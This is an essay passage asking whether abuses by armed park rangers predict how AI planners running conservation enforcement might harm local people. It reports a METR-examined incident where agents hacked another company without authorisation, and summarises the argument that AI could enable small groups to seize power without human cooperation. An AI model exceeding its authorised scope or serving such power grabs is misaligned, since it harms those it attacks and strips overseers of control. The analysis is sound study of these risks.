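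Prohibitions on harm are harder to write than penalties for it. Almost any armed patrol could hurt someone, so a ban on all risk would stop the patrols. The designers would have to choose a limit, such as a one in 10,000 chance of injury per patrol, and a park that ran 20,000 patrols a year could still expect up to two injuries. They would also have to define harm. If they counted only physical injury, the planner could evict 400 families as long as nobody got hurt. If they also counted losing access to firewood, the prohibition would rule out much of ordinary park management, including some rules most people would think reasonable.

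A prohibition also has to hold once the system is running. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without anyone's authorisation. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can exceed their authorised scope, so writing a limit down isn't enough. It bears only indirectly on conservation, because the agents were attacking computers, not protecting wildlife, and couldn't arrest or evict anybody. It therefore can't show that a goal of protecting nature would lead a system to coerce people.

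### What else drove the human institutions

The most serious problem with using the conduct of the parks' managers as evidence about AI is that they weren't planners with a single goal. They had budgets to defend, which gave conservation organisations a reason to call poaching a security threat. In Kruger, their careers depended partly on the number of dead rhinos. Concern for animals doesn't easily explain why colonial game laws favoured European hunters, and the men who circulated the woman's photograph at Corbett weren't protecting tigers.

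An AI system would not be seeking promotion or hold a grudge against a neighbouring village. If such motives were the main causes of abuse, the record is of little use in predicting how an AI system would behave.

Researchers would have to compare conservation forces with other armed forces in similar places to find out how much the goal of protecting animals contributed to abuse. If police guarding a mine raid as many homes as rangers guarding rhinos, that goal probably isn't what leads to raids. Assam offers a rough comparison, because human rights groups suspected the army of staging "encounters" there years before guards at Kaziranga began killing people in large numbers. That suggests that weapons and weak outside review can produce such deaths whether or not a force is protecting animals. Studying places with the same goal and less force, such as Chinko with its unarmed teams, would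 also help. Parks without serious abuse attract few investigators, so the famous cases can't show how often the goal leads to abuse.

Some of the differences favour people, however. Most people care at least a little about their neighbours without being told to, and a ranger sent to burn a house knows what it would be like to lose one. The planner takes into account only the penalties and prohibitions its designers gave it, so it will ignore any harm they left out.

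Even if an AI system in a park had no human motives, the wildlife agency that owned it would still be run by people who did. The agency would still have its budget, history and disputes over land, and its staff would write the system's instructions and supply much of its data. If they labelled everyone they had photographed inside the park as a poacher, the software would learn to do the same.

### Rangers who refuse, leak or take bribes

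Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that even dictators need the cooperation of others, because military force requires personnel and government action requires civil servants. They worry that AI systems which surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy could remove this need, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize power without persuading many others to take part. The threat Davidson studies is humans using AI to stage a coup, which could happen even if the AI did exactly what they told it to (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025).

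The mechanism is the same in a park, although a park is much smaller than a country and a park authority with robots would still answer to a government. Suppose a raid on a village requires 100 people, and each has a 1% chance of telling a journalist about it. If they decide independently, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will talk. If five operators could carry out the raid with machines, the chance would fall to about 5%, and an official planning something shameful would have much less reason to fear exposure.

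The success of this check is easy to exaggerate. In the best-known accounts from India and Africa, more people disclosed what happened than refused to take part. A guard at Kaziranga told the BBC about orders to shoot, and a former ranger in Zambia said that he had beaten and tortured suspects, but both had gone on doing the job. Refusals are also harder to find in the record, because a raid that a ranger declined to join may never have taken place. Leaks achieve little if nobody acts on them, and the Indian authorities responded to the BBC's film by punishing the BBC.

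Bribery is an even worse check. A corrupt ranger may let a hungry hunter go, but he may also tell a syndicate where the rhinos are, and he spares only people who can pay. Parks would be right to want enforcement that nobody could bribe. But a machine that couldn't be bribed would also ignore a villager's plea that she was only looking for her cow, unless someone had designed it to take such pleas into account.

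Human labour also limits how much enforcement there can be. Rangers have to sleep, and many in Kruger suffered from the strain of constant armed work. A force of drones and robots could search every house near a park every night if its owner paid for the electricity. Laws that seem tolerable when rangers enforce them now and then, such as a ban on collecting firewood, could become unbearable if machines enforced them every time.

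### How machines could reduce abuse

A serious counterargument is that machines could be less violent than human guards. A guard who meets an armed man in tall grass at night may shoot because he is afraid of dying. A machine has no life to defend, so it can keep its distance, follow the man and wait for daylight or the police. It needn't carry a weapon. It also wouldn't beat a suspect out of anger over a dead colleague. If designers had given machines strict rules and the machines had followed them, some of the people who died at Kaziranga would have survived, even with the same wildlife laws.

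Machines could also keep much better records. A drone can store its position, its video and every command its operator gave, whereas rangers might leave only a short report written by the man who fired. A court could also read λ, the weight that a planner like the one in the example gives to a harmed household. Nobody could look up the weight a park director gave, and he may never have thought about it. A court would have more trouble with a neural network, where that number might not exist in a form anyone could find.

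But the records help only if someone outside the park can see them and act on them. Perfect video would have changed little in Assam while guards had their legal protection. The restraint isn't guaranteed either, because an agency that chooses cautious rules this year could loosen them next year with a software update, without having to retrain or persuade rangers.

Errors would spread differently too. A frightened guard's mistake is confined to one encounter, but a fault in shared software could make every drone in the country misidentify a walking stick as a rifle. Once engineers found the fault, they could correct it everywhere at once, far faster than anyone could change the habits of several hundred men. Before then, however, it might have hurt people in dozens of parks. Managers would therefore want to test a system in one place, without weapons, before using it in many.

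### Machines that already kill animals

Conservationists have already delegated the killing of some animals to machines. Australia's best-known example is the Felixer, a solar-powered device placed beside routes that feral cats use. According to Feral Cat and Fox's *Feral cat management tool*, newer models use an AI camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to distinguish cats from other animals and from people. When a cat walks past within range, the device sprays it with gel containing 8 milligrams of a poison called 1080. The cat licks off the gel while grooming and dies.

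No human approves each shot, and the device resets itself afterwards, but its freedom is very narrow because it can't move or add foxes or people to its targets. PestSmart's *Felixer grooming traps* (2020) says that each unit holds 20 cartridges, but that the Australian regulator normally allows only 10 at a time unless monthly servicing is impractical. This limits how many animals a faulty unit could poison before someone visits it. The device is also prohibited from firing at people, regardless of how many native animals it might save by killing a cat, but this protection is only as reliable as the sensors that recognise a person.

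The Felixer also needs more human help than the word "autonomous" suggests. *The bush turkey among the cats*, an article from 4S, a scholarly society for the study of science and technology, examines cases where the device misrecognises animals and how its users respond. It calls Felixers "anything but 'set and forget'". Users must know the land and how cats behave, and be able to modify the hardware. If the same is true of more ambitious systems, parks will still need skilled staff who can notice when something is wrong.

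*Felixer trials in the southern jarrah forest* reports four trials in Western Australia that compared how often cameras detected cats just before and just after Felixers were switched on. The change ranged from a 49% fall to a 4% rise, and only one trial showed a significant fall compared with a similar site that had no active devices. Other cats can move in very quickly after some die, which may explain the weak results. People still decide how many Felixers to use and where, but an autonomous planner told to reduce the number of cats might ask for many more devices over a much larger area, and it would have a conservation reason for doing so.

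Engineers in Australia have also built underwater robots that recognise crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, and kill them by injection. These robots must move about and search for their targets, so they resemble a patrolling machine more than a fixed trap does. But nobody lives on the reef, and controlling people would not help a robot kill starfish.

These machines show that conservationists will let software kill without a person approving each kill. They are weak evidence that software with a conservation goal will seek power over people, since none of them can make plans that involve people. They do affect people in a small way. The Felixer takes a photograph whenever something crosses its detection beam, so, like any camera trap, it can photograph people unintentionally ("human bycatch").

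### Wild places managed by AI

A more ambitious proposal is to hand the management of a whole site to an autonomous system. In *Designing Autonomy*, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) observe that keeping places wild takes more and more human work, and that several projects already use partly automated tools to sow seed or eradicate invasive species. They ask whether a deep-learning system could sustain the autonomy of ecological processes at designated sites without direct human intervention. They present this as an idea to explore and discuss both the ethical and technical questions it raises.

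A system like this would have far more discretion than a cat trap, because it would have to decide which species belonged, which changes to resist and which to leave alone. If it controlled only seeding drones and weeding robots, it could make ecological mistakes but couldn't drive people out. The danger would grow if a park connected it to the cameras, gates and ranger dispatch that many protected areas already have.

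Unlike the planner's goal, the system's goal could also make excluding people an end in itself. The planner excluded people only when that saved enough animals, so an extra option such as dehorning could make exclusion unnecessary. But if designers defined wildness as the absence of human influence, a woman cutting grass would count as damage even if no animal suffered, and no alternative could make excluding her unnecessary. Designers could avoid building fortress conservation into the objective by measuring the health of the forest and treating the people who use it lawfully as part of the place, but they would need to agree with those people on what lawful use was before the system started work.
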